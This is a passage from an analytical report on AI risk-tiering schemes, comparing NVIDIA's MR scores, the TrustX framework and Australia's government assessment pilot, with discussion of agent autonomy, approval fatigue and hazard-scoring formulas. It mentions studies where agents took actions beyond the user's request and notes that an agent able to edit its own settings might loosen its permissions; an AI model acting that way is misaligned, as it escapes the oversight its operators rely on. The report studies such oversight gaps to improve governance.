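The security level is the same in both columns because an approval prompt doesn't reduce the number of paths the agent could take. On Toh and Jain's scale, the result depends on how literally an assessor reads the top level. On a literal reading, Claude Code gets a 4 because it can start other agents, even if a person approves every command.

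The user-role scale is hard to apply to the default mode. By Feng and colleagues' reasoning, an agent that needs permission for each action has little autonomy, which suggests level 2. But the user spends much of the session approving actions, and level 4 is called "approver". With permission prompts off, the user can still interrupt and redirect the agent. This rules out level 5, although the agent would get the top rating in NVIDIA's row.

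*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) also reports trouble with these levels. Software developers in its pilot survey found the five roles difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. A buyer who hears that an agent is "level 4" therefore needs to know which scale the seller used and which mode was rated.

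### What a level leaves out

Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs continuously in the background with no tool except a calculator. NVIDIA would rate it MR5 for autonomy, though it can only do arithmetic. A supervised agent with the password to a company's main customer database would get MR4. NVIDIA's security guide attributes most of the risk to tools, such as those that make purchases, send emails or move a robot. Without a sensitive tool, the main danger from a manipulated agent is misinformation. Some schemes, such as Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), score permissions, reach and reversibility separately from autonomy.

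Real usage also shows that more autonomous actions are not always riskier. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Automated checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A company that sorted by autonomy alone would examine the system checks before the chemical handling.

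Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. None of the five entries in NVIDIA's row distinguishes an agent that edits backed-up files from one that sends payments.

The row doesn't distinguish short runs from long ones either. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an unnoticed error at each step, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is 18% over 20 steps and more than 99% over 500. Both runs would be rated MR5 if nobody approved the steps.

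### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by its user. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest runs grew quickly. In late September 2025, one run in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

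Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work, but acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. For irreversible actions, such as sending an email, interrupting is a weaker safeguard than approval because the user may react too late.

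In the sample of customers' agents, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The true share is probably lower, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so the work that is hardest to check tends to get less supervision.

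These data come from one company and end in early 2026. Nearly half the customers' actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result before relying on it. Agents in law or medicine may get less freedom, or the same freedom with less checking.

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how independently they let agents work on eleven activities. About half gave agents high autonomy for testing, and about a third did so for planning. But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. So an assessor who knows what an agent is for still knows little about how much freedom a particular user will give it. Anthropic similarly concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine autonomy in practice, and that tests before release can't fully capture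 it. This is a problem for NVIDIA's preliminary assessment, which takes place during the design phase.

### Whether people read what they approve

If a product rates MR5 on autonomy alone, adding a step where people approve its actions can lower the rating to MR4. A business unit leader can then approve the product instead of an independent committee. The lower rating is justified only if people use the step to refuse bad actions.

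Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic describes an "approval fatigue" in which they stop paying close attention. Most of these requests may deserve approval, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users' accounts of their own habits are more worrying. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected to having to click something "every 10 seconds". But 76.6% said they take more care when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

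Wu and colleagues found that 64% of the developers they studied often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully review the code an agent writes, 61% often skipped close review of at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems skipped close review more often than others for six of the seven types. Developers who granted agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at approval requests. The sample came from social media and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

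Yan (2026) measured this more directly in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. The rate falls to 32% without one harmless-looking action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved.

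Approval prompts therefore caught about two thirds of the more questionable actions. But the session was short and involved no real money or messages, and people who see such prompts every day for months may do worse. Letting users set rules in advance didn't help. Participants in that group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task.

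A company could run a similar test on its own product before accepting an MR4 rating. It would plant harmless requests that go beyond the task and count how often users refuse them. If users rarely refuse, the agent is closer to "without user approval" than to "with human oversight", whatever its designers intended.

### When the customer builds the agent

NVIDIA's autonomy row starts at MR1 with an inference API, and an assessor would presumably give the same rating to a bare model file, which has no tools and no step for human approval. A retailer can download an object detector and connect it to a door lock, creating a product that belongs in MR5. The low autonomy rating matters less for a general-purpose language model, since its capabilities should put it in MR4 or MR5 anyway. For a narrow model, the customer's design can account for the whole difference between the model's rating and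 the product's.

Often only the customer can set the level of autonomy. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose operators configure the approval rules for every coding agent. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it needs confirmation to change other files or submit a computing job. The operators require confirmation for other files because an agent that could freely edit its own settings might loosen its permissions.

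The developer of a model still has some influence. NVIDIA also describes safeguards for the layers around a model, including a secure runtime called OpenShell and the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. NVIDIA could ship those layers with approval prompts switched on. But customers who download open weights can ignore those layers, and Toh and Jain point out that customers can put a model inside an autonomous agent without the developer knowing.

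*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assesses products that let customers build their own agents by the most capable version a customer could readily configure. NVIDIA could likewise rate each of its models at the highest autonomy that customers can easily give it. This would close the gap, but nearly every language model that can use tools would become MR5, and the committee would have a long queue of models.

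An easier option is for the developer to state the highest level of autonomy it has tested, and with which tools. Feng and colleagues propose a similar measure, in which an outside body issues a certificate that sets an agent's maximum autonomy with specified tools in a specified environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed. If a model card included the same information, customers could check whether the agent they plan to build goes beyond what the developer tested.

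## Turning the ratings into a tier, and what each tier requires

An assessor who has rated a product's capabilities, use and autonomy has three numbers, but the company needs a single tier to decide who reviews the product. Under NVIDIA's highest-score rule, the worst of the three ratings becomes the product's MR score, and low ratings on the other criteria can't offset it. Simkin and colleagues attach these duties to the scores:

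| MR score | Work required | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| MR1 and MR2 | Engineers document evaluation results | Nobody named |
| MR3 | Engineers document safeguards and evaluation results, with periodic reviews | Nobody named |
| MR4 | A completed detailed assessment | The business unit's leader |
| MR5 | A completed detailed assessment | An independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee |

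MR1 and MR2 carry the same duties, so an assessor needn't spend long choosing between them. The boundary between MR3 and MR4 matters most, because a detailed assessment is compulsory from MR4 up. Below MR4, the preliminary assessment can still recommend parts of the detailed one. At MR4 and MR5 the team does the same work and only the approver differs. That difference could still affect the outcome, because a business unit leader, unlike a committee, usually has products to launch.

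Neither approver has a published pass mark. Simkin and colleagues write that the MR score is "correlated to the maximum permissible harm", which suggests that NVIDIA tolerates different amounts of harm in different tiers, but they don't state the amounts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives NVIDIA 10% for defining its risk tolerance in words and 0% for defining it in numbers. The reviewers add that this would be easy to fix. NVIDIA's detailed assessment already scores each hazard after safeguards, so the company would only have to name a score that every product must stay below. Until it does, two approvers could reach opposite decisions about the same residual risk without either breaking a rule.

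### Four products and their tiers

The ratings below are one reading of NVIDIA's entries.

| Product | Capability | Use | Autonomy | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop stock counter whose results an employee checks | MR1 | MR1 | MR1 | MR1 |
| Surgical-instrument detector that shows its results to a nurse | MR1 | MR3 | MR1 | MR3 |
| Shop-entry detector that locks the door without approval | MR1 | MR1 | MR5 | MR5 |
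| General-purpose language model offered through an interface | MR4 or MR5 | MR1 | MR1 | MR4 or MR5 |

The language model belongs in MR5 if users can type any request they like, because its capabilities are then undefined.

The shop-entry detector is therefore in the same tier as a frontier model. Simkin and colleagues intended MR5 to have two routes, one through undefined capabilities and the other through high autonomy, but the committee's work differs greatly between them. For the detector, it has to ask what happens when the count is wrong and whether people can get out, which might take an afternoon. For the frontier model, it has to consider hazards that may not exist, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and NVIDIA plans to stress-test such models against extreme scenarios. The committee could plan its time better if it received all three ratings along with the tier,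 because it would see that the detector is a 1-1-5 and the model a 5-1-1.

The order of the door and the surgical detector is harder to defend. A clamp left inside a patient is worse than a door that locks too early, yet the door needs a committee's approval and the surgical detector doesn't even need a detailed assessment. The highest-score rule only works if a given number means roughly the same risk on every criterion. Simkin and colleagues don't show that MR3 for healthcare is less dangerous than MR5 for autonomy, and in this example it probably isn't.

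The retailer can also lower the door's tier by redesigning the product. If the software needs an employee's approval before it locks the door, the product drops to MR4. If the software only displays the number of people inside and an employee operates the lock, the product drops to MR1, and the engineers only have to record their test results. This gives designers a reason to avoid autonomy they don't need, which is mostly good.

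A highest-score rule also tends to fill the upper tiers. NVIDIA's table has four possible ratings for use and five each for capability and autonomy, which makes 100 combinations. One gives MR1, seven give MR2, 19 give MR3, 37 give MR4 and 36 give MR5. A detailed assessment is compulsory at MR4 and MR5, so 73 of the 100 combinations require one. Real products don't spread evenly over the combinations, and a company that mostly sells simple detectors to shops would have to assess far fewer than 73% of its products in detail.

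### What the highest score and the average each miss

The obvious alternative is to average the three ratings. Here is what would happen to four products if NVIDIA did so and rounded to the nearest tier:

| Product | Capability, use, autonomy | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical-instrument detector | 1, 3, 1 | MR3 | 1.67, so MR2 |
| Shop-entry detector without approval | 1, 1, 5 | MR5 | 2.33, so MR2 |
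| Frontier model offered through an interface | 5, 1, 1 | MR5 | 2.33, so MR2 |
| Face recognition for an army, as an agent that an operator oversees | 4, 4, 4 | MR4 | 4.00, so MR4 |

Averaging the ratings would put a frontier model in a tier where engineers only document their evaluation results. The model's low ratings for use and autonomy would offset its high capability ratings, even though they don't make those capabilities any safer. An average also assumes that the step from MR1 to MR2 is as large as the step from MR4 to MR5. And a company could lower almost every average, without making anything safer, by adding a few criteria on which most products score 1.

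The highest-score rule can underrate a product that is fairly dangerous in several ways at once. The army's system identifies people by their faces, is used where a mistaken identity can kill someone, and acts largely on its own. Each of these makes the others worse, but the rule treats multiple MR4 ratings the same as one. As a result, a business unit leader can approve the army's system, while the shop door goes to a committee. NVIDIA could correct this by moving any product with two or more MR4 ratings up to MR5. The army's system would then go to the committee, and the surgical detector and the shop door would keep their current tiers.

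Multiplying the ratings to set the tier wouldn't work well. The army's system would score 64 out of a possible 100, but the frontier model would score 5, the same as the shop door and only slightly more than the surgical detector's 3. Multiplication does reflect how some dangers depend on each other, and NVIDIA uses it to score individual hazards in the detailed assessment.

### Twelve scores for one agent

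The TrustX scheme, which Liu and colleagues designed for AI agents that organisations build for themselves, appears to combine both methods. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Nine cover the agent's autonomy, the scope of its decisions, whether errors can build up over linked steps, what it is allowed to do, which systems it can reach, how many people a failure would affect, how much information it retains, whether anyone can undo its actions and whether it controls other agents. The other three cover how sensitive the data is, whether the agent could piece together something private from harmless fragments, and the routes by which data can leave.

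The assessor then works out the average and the highest score, and separately picks one of the five user roles from Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale. The tier follows from these rules:

- **High:** any dimension scores 3, or the user is only an observer (autonomy level 5).
- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 also lift a borderline case from low to medium.
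- **Low:** every dimension scores 1, and the average is below 1.5.

TrustX sets an agent's tier by its highest score. The average can never change the tier, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate medium from low. If every score is 1, the average is also 1 and the agent is low. A highest score of 2 makes the agent medium and a highest score of 3 makes it high, whatever the average is.

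Their example of a decision support system, which advises people but leaves the decision to them, shows how much the tier depends on the rule used. The system scores 1 on eight dimensions, 2 on three and 3 on one. The 3 is for data, because some such systems use regulated data, for instance in medicine or finance. The scores total 17, so the average is 17 ÷ 12 = 1.42. An average rule with a cut-off of 1.5 would put the system in the low tier, where typical controls are documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. The highest-score rule puts it in the high tier, which requires outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and possibly the board's approval. The stricter result seems right for a system that handles patients' records, but the outside validators would need to know that the problem is the data, since the other eleven scores give little cause for concern.

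Liu and colleagues score seven kinds of agent as illustrations, and four come out high, three medium and none low. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is rated medium, because it remembers the session and can see internal code, although elsewhere in the paper they expect such a tool to be low. Scoring twelve dimensions makes a low rating unlikely. If a product has a 10% chance of getting the top score on any one criterion, independently of the others, its chance of getting at least one top score is 27% with three criteria and 72% with twelve. Real criteria overlap, so the true increase is smaller, but a company that sets the tier by the highest score should still expect more products in its top tier when it adds criteria.

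The rule also lets any single score decide the tier. Liu and colleagues score their example transaction agent 1 for what it may do, which in their rubric means it can only read or advise. Yet they describe such agents as executing purchases and payments, and full authority to execute transactions scores a 3 in the rubric. Correcting that score would raise the average only from 1.25 to 1.42, but would move the agent from the medium tier to the high tier.

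Liu and colleagues consider the objection that their scheme is too restrictive. They mention ambient voice technology, which they say has drastically improved clinical efficiency and which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite the technology's high-risk features. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build in protections. This is convincing if the high tier means a closer look, but less so if most agents end up needing the board's approval, because a board approving dozens of agents will hardly study any of them.

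TrustX's separate checklist would be worth copying. It covers such things as credit decisions and financial transactions. The answers help to select the recommended controls but don't affect the tier, so the company can ask about more risks without pushing more products into the top tier.

### The Australian pilot

From September to November 2024, staff at 21 Australian government agencies tested a two-stage assessment on their own AI projects. For the first stage, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, an official rated nine risks as low, medium or high. The risks included unfair discrimination, privacy problems and damage to public confidence in the government. The official looked up each rating on a grid of five levels of likelihood and five levels of consequence. Only six of the grid's 25 cells are low, and a harm almost certain to happen counts as medium even if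 its consequences are insignificant.

If all nine risks were low, an executive could agree to end the assessment there. If any risk was medium or higher, the agency had to complete a full assessment, change the project's scope, function or safeguards until every risk was low, or abandon the project. This is also a highest-score rule, but with a lower threshold than NVIDIA's. The surgical detector would be very unlikely to be rated low for the risk of harming people, so it would need a full assessment under the Australian rule, while NVIDIA's MR3 doesn't require one.

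The agencies reported 43 assessments, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. Twenty-two ended after the first stage, 14 went further, and the agencies didn't specify the type of the other seven. Only two projects were rated high-risk. None of the 14 longer assessments was complete by the end of the pilot, and none got through the legal review. Some were for low-risk projects that staff had continued to assess as an exercise.

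According to nearly 90% of the 23 survey responses, the first-stage form took five working days or less to fill in, though one assessment involved more than 20 officials and took over 20 working days. About two thirds of responses also reported that the assessment had identified risks the agency's existing processes would have missed, and 41% reported changes to the project as a result.

It is less clear whether the right projects stopped at the first stage. The Digital Transformation Agency lists several possible reasons why so few went on, including the short pilot, the agencies' caution about AI, and officials who knew little about AI and rated some projects low that deserved a higher rating. It found some support for the last reason in interviews and surveys, which showed that less experienced officials tended to underrate or overlook risks. It considered adding a checklist of features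 that would automatically lift a project above low. NVIDIA's table already works like that to some extent, because an assessor who knows nothing about surgery can still see that healthcare is MR3.

The form also required officials to rate each risk after counting any safeguards, including ones the agency only planned to add. They had to judge both how dangerous a project was and how well its safeguards would work. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* says this made subjective and inconsistent ratings more likely. In 43% of the survey responses, staff named the risk assessment as particularly challenging.

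### What replaced the pilot

The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced the pilot's results and the form's new name, the AI impact assessment tool, in November 2025. The first version of its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) followed on 1 December. It begins with a check, before any rating, of whether a project needs an impact assessment. A project needs one if, for instance, its failure could cause more than insignificant harm, it materially influences administrative decisions, or it uses personal data. Incidental uses, such as a grammar checker in ordinary office software, normally fall outside the policy.

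Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, officials now rate inherent risk by assuming only the baseline or standard controls that already exist. For example, they count an agency's usual login system but not a new content filter. This is slightly more lenient than ignoring every safeguard, and agencies may disagree about which controls are standard. The highest rating in any category becomes the overall rating, and officials who can't agree on a rating must choose the higher one.

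Officials must still fully assess, redesign or end a project with a medium or high rating. But under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome*, they can no longer avoid the full assessment by improving the safeguards. A redesign must change the project's scope or function.

The assessment has also become compulsory for projects that the policy covers, with a deadline of 30 April 2027 for systems already in use. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, a board or senior executive must oversee every project with a high inherent risk. An agency that deploys such a project must also report it to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least every 12 months. For medium-risk projects, agencies only have to consider such oversight. Any rating above low triggers the full assessment, but only a high rating requires senior oversight.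 The Australian government thus separates two decisions that are made together under NVIDIA's MR score.

### Lowering a tier by restricting use

NVIDIA treats safeguards in nearly the same way as the new Australian tool. Ordinary safeguards don't change a model's MR score, but Simkin and colleagues let a team lower it from MR5 to MR4 by technically restricting the model to the conditions in which the team evaluated it.

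There is a good reason to treat safeguards differently from restrictions on use. The tier determines who checks the safeguards, so a team that could lower its tier by promising good safeguards would avoid the check that might show they don't work. The Australian pilot had this weakness. By contrast, a restriction on use changes the facts that the assessor rated. For example, a language model that accepts only insurance claim forms no longer offers its users a wide variety of undefined capabilities.

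But restrictions are safeguards too. Simkin and colleagues' ways of reducing risk include limiting the types of input a model can process and withholding advanced autonomy functions. A team could therefore present the same input filter as a safeguard that doesn't change the score or as a restriction that lowers it. The best way to decide is to look at what the filter lets through. A filter that blocks only known bad requests leaves the range of possible uses open, while engineers can test what remains if the filter accepts only a short list of inputs.

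NVIDIA's rule also gives odd results for some measures that clearly reduce risk. A push bar on the shop door doesn't lower the score because it counts as a safeguard, but an approval step does lower it, even if the employee approves everything without looking. An automated vehicle confined to a fenced track at walking pace is far safer than one on public roads, but both get MR3 for use because both are in transportation. In practice, a restriction lowers the score only if it changes an entry in NVIDIA's table.

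The step from MR5 to MR4 is fairly safe, because the team still has to complete a detailed assessment, in which specialists can try to break the restriction. A larger drop would be riskier. Suppose an insurer restricts its model to accepting claim forms and returning a category. An assessor might then rate it MR2 for capability (text generation), MR2 for use case (financial services) and MR1 for autonomy. The product would drop from MR5 to MR2, and nobody outside the engineering team would have to test the restriction. Simkin and colleagues set no limit on how far a restriction can lower a score. A company could require an independent test of the restriction before any product drops below MR4.

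To justify a lower score, the restriction also has to last, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. NVIDIA's licence agreements prohibit some applications, but they only give the company legal grounds to object. A downloadable general-purpose model should therefore normally keep its original score.

Some other schemes let ordinary safeguards count. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests that some safeguards could move a system into a lower tier. The Western Australian Government sends a project to its AI Advisory Board if the residual risk is mid-range or higher. This saves the board time, but it relies on project teams to recognise and report how much risk remains. Every project that costs more than A$5 million also goes to the board, regardless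 of its risk. This is a partial remedy, because a project's cost is much harder to underrate than its risk, although it is only a crude guide to that risk.

These schemes conflict with NVIDIA's less than they seem to, because inherent and residual risk suit different decisions. Inherent risk is better for deciding who should examine a product, since nobody knows how good the safeguards are until someone has examined them. The decision to release the product is better based on residual risk, and Caputo and colleagues would not deploy a system whose risks remain unacceptable after every safeguard. For example, vehicle perception software that never makes mistakes should go through the same examination as software that often does, but pass more easily.

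## Carrying out the detailed assessment

Every product rated MR4 or MR5 goes on to the detailed assessment, which Simkin and colleagues divide into five components: use case specification, hazard identification, risk analysis, risk mitigation and risk evaluation. The shop-door controller is a convenient example because its hazards are few and easy to picture.

### Use case specification

The specification covers the product's objectives, architecture, development process and operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the product should work. Simkin and colleagues want the domain to include the people the product affects and, for an image model, what the surroundings look like.

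Suppose the door team plans its tests from the domain and distinguishes four kinds of lighting, five levels of crowding and three camera heights. At 50 video clips for each of the 60 combinations, the team needs 3,000 clips. Testing this many is worthwhile if the detector performs poorly in particular conditions. If it misses a fifth of the people in dim light when the camera is low, and almost nobody otherwise, its overall accuracy is still about 98%, but separate results for the 60 combinations would expose the problem.

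Teams also have to list any condition that affects the model's predictions but that they can't measure or haven't labelled. If nobody has marked which clips show wheelchair users, for example, the team can't tell whether the detector counts them properly. Simkin and colleagues treat such a gap as a limitation of the evaluation.

NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes how the company's engineers label the conditions of each recording as well as the objects in it, so they can test a model across different weather, scenes and times of day. They also plan for a car leaving its domain. If heavy rain impairs the sensors, the car hands control to the driver, and if the danger is significant it comes to a safe stop. Simkin and colleagues' description of the domain includes no such fallback, though many products need one. For example, the door controller should unlock the door when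 the lights fail.

A domain for text is harder to define. A team whose model processes insurance claims can specify the languages, the types of claim and the length of the forms, but nobody can complete such a list for a general-purpose model.

### The V-model and four kinds of product

Down the left arm of the V-model, engineers break general requirements into detailed ones. Up the right arm, they run the matching tests, first on the parts and then on the whole. NVIDIA uses separate V-models for the system, the model and the dataset. For the door controller, they might contain pairs like these:

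| V-model | Requirement | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| System | Nobody gets trapped in the shop | Staff try to leave while the door is locking |
| Model | The count is within one person of the truth | Engineers compare the model's counts with hand counts |
| Dataset | The clips include children, prams and wheelchairs | Engineers check how many clips show each |

The pairing makes it obvious when a requirement has no test. Teams go through the V several times as the product matures or as they discover new hazards.

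How much of this work a team can do depends on what NVIDIA is shipping. If a model has no specific use case, Simkin and colleagues apply controls only to the model and its data, because there is no system to design. The same people-counting software could reach a customer in four forms:

| Product | What the team can specify | Where it can add controls |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model file | Assumptions about use | Training data and model |
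| Container | The same, plus the software the model depends on | Training data, model and bundled software |
| Web interface | Assumptions about use, plus the service NVIDIA runs | The model and its data, plus logs, rate limits and restrictions on inputs and outputs |
| Complete system | A full operational design domain | Data, model and everything around them, such as the door itself |

In the model file, the team can't score the hazard of trapping people because it doesn't know whether the counter will control a door. It can record that it tested the counter only indoors, with up to 40 people in view. A customer who wants to use the counter to control a door has to carry out the rest of the assessment.

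### Hazard identification

NVIDIA gives its teams a repository of potential hazards, mapped to "assets" such as the input data, the model and the output. The company compiled it from consultations, market data and public records of AI failures, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Teams look for hazards under each of NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI principles, which the company derives from human rights and legal principles, so they consider more than physical safety. The door team might list trapping people, failing to detect wheelchair users and leaking the camera's recordings.

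A repository of known hazards is most useful for a product with a narrow purpose. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models may pose hazards nobody has seen yet, and plan extra stress tests for those. They also recommend interviewing engineers, who may have noticed warning signs that no benchmark measures.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave NVIDIA only 10% for its plans to use findings from red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave. They think the stress tests cover hazards that NVIDIA has already listed. They would like testers to search without a list, and related hazards to be re-examined whenever a new one is found.

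### Risk analysis

The team then scores each hazard with this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency represents likelihood, the first bracket represents severity and the second represents what NVIDIA calls observability. The possible values are:

| Factor | Ratings and values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | High probability 4; medium 3; low 2; very low 1 |
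| Duration | Permanent 2; intermittent 1; transient 0.5 |
| Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2; rapid 1; gradual or cumulative 0.5 |
| Detectability | Latent fault 2; hard to detect 1; easily detectable 0.5 |
| Predictability | Random 2; uniform 1; localised 0.5 |

The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

One hazard is that the door locks while people are trying to leave. The team might rate its frequency low (2), its duration intermittent (1) and its onset instantaneous (2). A miscount would be hard for staff to detect (1) and could happen at random (2). The score is 2 × (1 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 18.

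Another team could easily reach a different number, because Simkin and colleagues don't define the ratings further. For instance, they give no failure rate that separates "low" from "medium" probability. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear how NVIDIA arrives at the individual ratings. They gave the company 0% for defining a method of risk modelling, meaning a way to trace how a hazard leads to harm.

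### What the score leaves out

NVIDIA has not published an analysis of how its formula behaves, but the table is small enough to check by hand. The calculations below use only NVIDIA's published values but are not NVIDIA's own.

The ratings can be combined in 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 ways, which produce just 36 different scores. Only four of those scores (36, 40, 48 and 64) lie in the upper half of the scale, and only 18 combinations reach them. A score of 32 is therefore close to the top, even though it is half the maximum.

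Small disagreements between assessors can also lead to very different scores. An assessor who chooses a low frequency and the middle rating for everything else gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A colleague who rates all five factors one step higher gets 3 × 4 × 4 = 48.

A more serious fault is that no factor measures how badly a hazard hurts people or how many people it hurts. Duration captures some of the severity, since a death is permanent and a headache isn't, but the loss of a holiday photo is permanent too. A software fault that locks the doors of 500 shops at once can get the same score as a fault that locks one. The table uses "localised" as a rating for predictability, not for how far the harm spreads.

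The severity bracket also understates slow harms. If a hiring model gradually shuts a group of people out of a profession for good, the harm scores 2 for duration and 0.5 for speed of onset, a total of 2.5. A display that suddenly flickers for a second gets the same total, with 0.5 for duration and 2 for speed. This makes comparisons between discrimination and other kinds of harm unreliable.

The formula can rank a deadly hazard below a nuisance. For example, a latent fault in a car's perception software might have a very low probability of appearing, but occur at random and kill a passenger instantly. It would score 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16, the highest score a hazard with very low probability can get. A translation app, by contrast, might often garble a sentence. The problem is intermittent, appears rapidly and at random, and is easy to spot, so the user tries again. It would score 4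 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 20. A team that addressed the highest scores first would fix the translation app before the car.

The formula can also greatly understate the difference between two equally harmful hazards. It gives a hazard with a high probability only four times the weight of one with a very low probability. If the first occurs daily and the second once in ten years, the first actually occurs about 3,650 times as often.

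### The dispute over risk scores

Engineers have argued about such scores for years. Many use a risk matrix, a grid that combines ratings for likelihood and severity. Others rate occurrence, severity and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. NVIDIA's formula resembles the second method.

In 2008 the risk analyst Anthony Cox criticized the grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats one of his examples. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. An American military standard would arguably put both in its highest frequency class. Because a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, the first machine gets a medium rating, while the second gets a high one. But five ounces an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week,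 so the machine with the lower rating spills more than five times as much fuel.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when the more likely risks tend to be less severe. Suppose a matrix rates a risk low if its likelihood and its loss are both under 50%, high if both are over 50%, and medium otherwise. A 70% chance of losing 5% of a budget is then a medium risk, with an expected loss of 3.5%. A 40% chance of losing 35% is a low risk, though its expected loss is 14%. Hazards in AI products may often follow this pattern, because companies tend to fix failures that are both frequent and severe before release.

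Multiplying ratings is a further problem because the numbers only rank the classes. A 4 is worse than a 2 but needn't be twice as bad. Krisper points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" by "low severity", and that replacing the words with numbers doesn't make the result meaningful. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on IT security, works through a typical matrix and finds scenarios with the same score whose real risks differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

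People who use these scores can reasonably defend them. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) scored 44 ways in which proton therapy, a radiation treatment for cancer, can go wrong. They first scored the treatment without a check of the individual patient's plan, then with each of three kinds of check. Checks based on the machine's log files lowered the total score by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7% and an independent calculation of the dose by 8.5%.

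Emert and colleagues accept most of the criticism. They cite a study in which risk priority numbers varied about tenfold even among experienced assessors, and they say their percentages do not measure clinical risk. They claim that the scores can show how different safeguards change one process if the same scales are used throughout and readers look at broad patterns instead of single scores.

Simkin and colleagues defend their formula similarly, writing that "the exact quantity of each individual risk does not provide much insight" and that relative levels are far more valuable. A rough score does little harm when a team uses it to decide what to discuss first, because someone can object that a passenger's death matters more than a garbled sentence.

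But NVIDIA wants to use its scores for more than Emert and colleagues do. It wants to compare many models and types of risk, and to guide trade-offs between them. The proton therapy scores also include a severity rating that runs from no effects to catastrophic. A ranking can still be useful if its numbers are imprecise, but it can't put deaths above nuisances if no rating distinguishes them.

Krisper would have assessors drop ratings and instead estimate a range for each quantity, such as two to ten failures a year. A computer would then draw many random values from those ranges to produce a curve showing the chance that losses exceed any given amount. A company can compare this curve with the losses it is willing to bear. This would work for the door, because engineers can count failures and the shop can estimate the cost of each. It would be much harder for disinformation, because people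 disagree even about what unit to measure harm in.

### How carmakers score hazards

ISO 26262, the car-safety standard, also uses ratings, but one of them, severity, is for injury. It runs from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure runs from E1, for situations that most drivers meet less than once a year, to E4, for those that arise on almost every drive. Controllability runs from C1, where nearly anyone could avoid the harm, to C3, where few people could.

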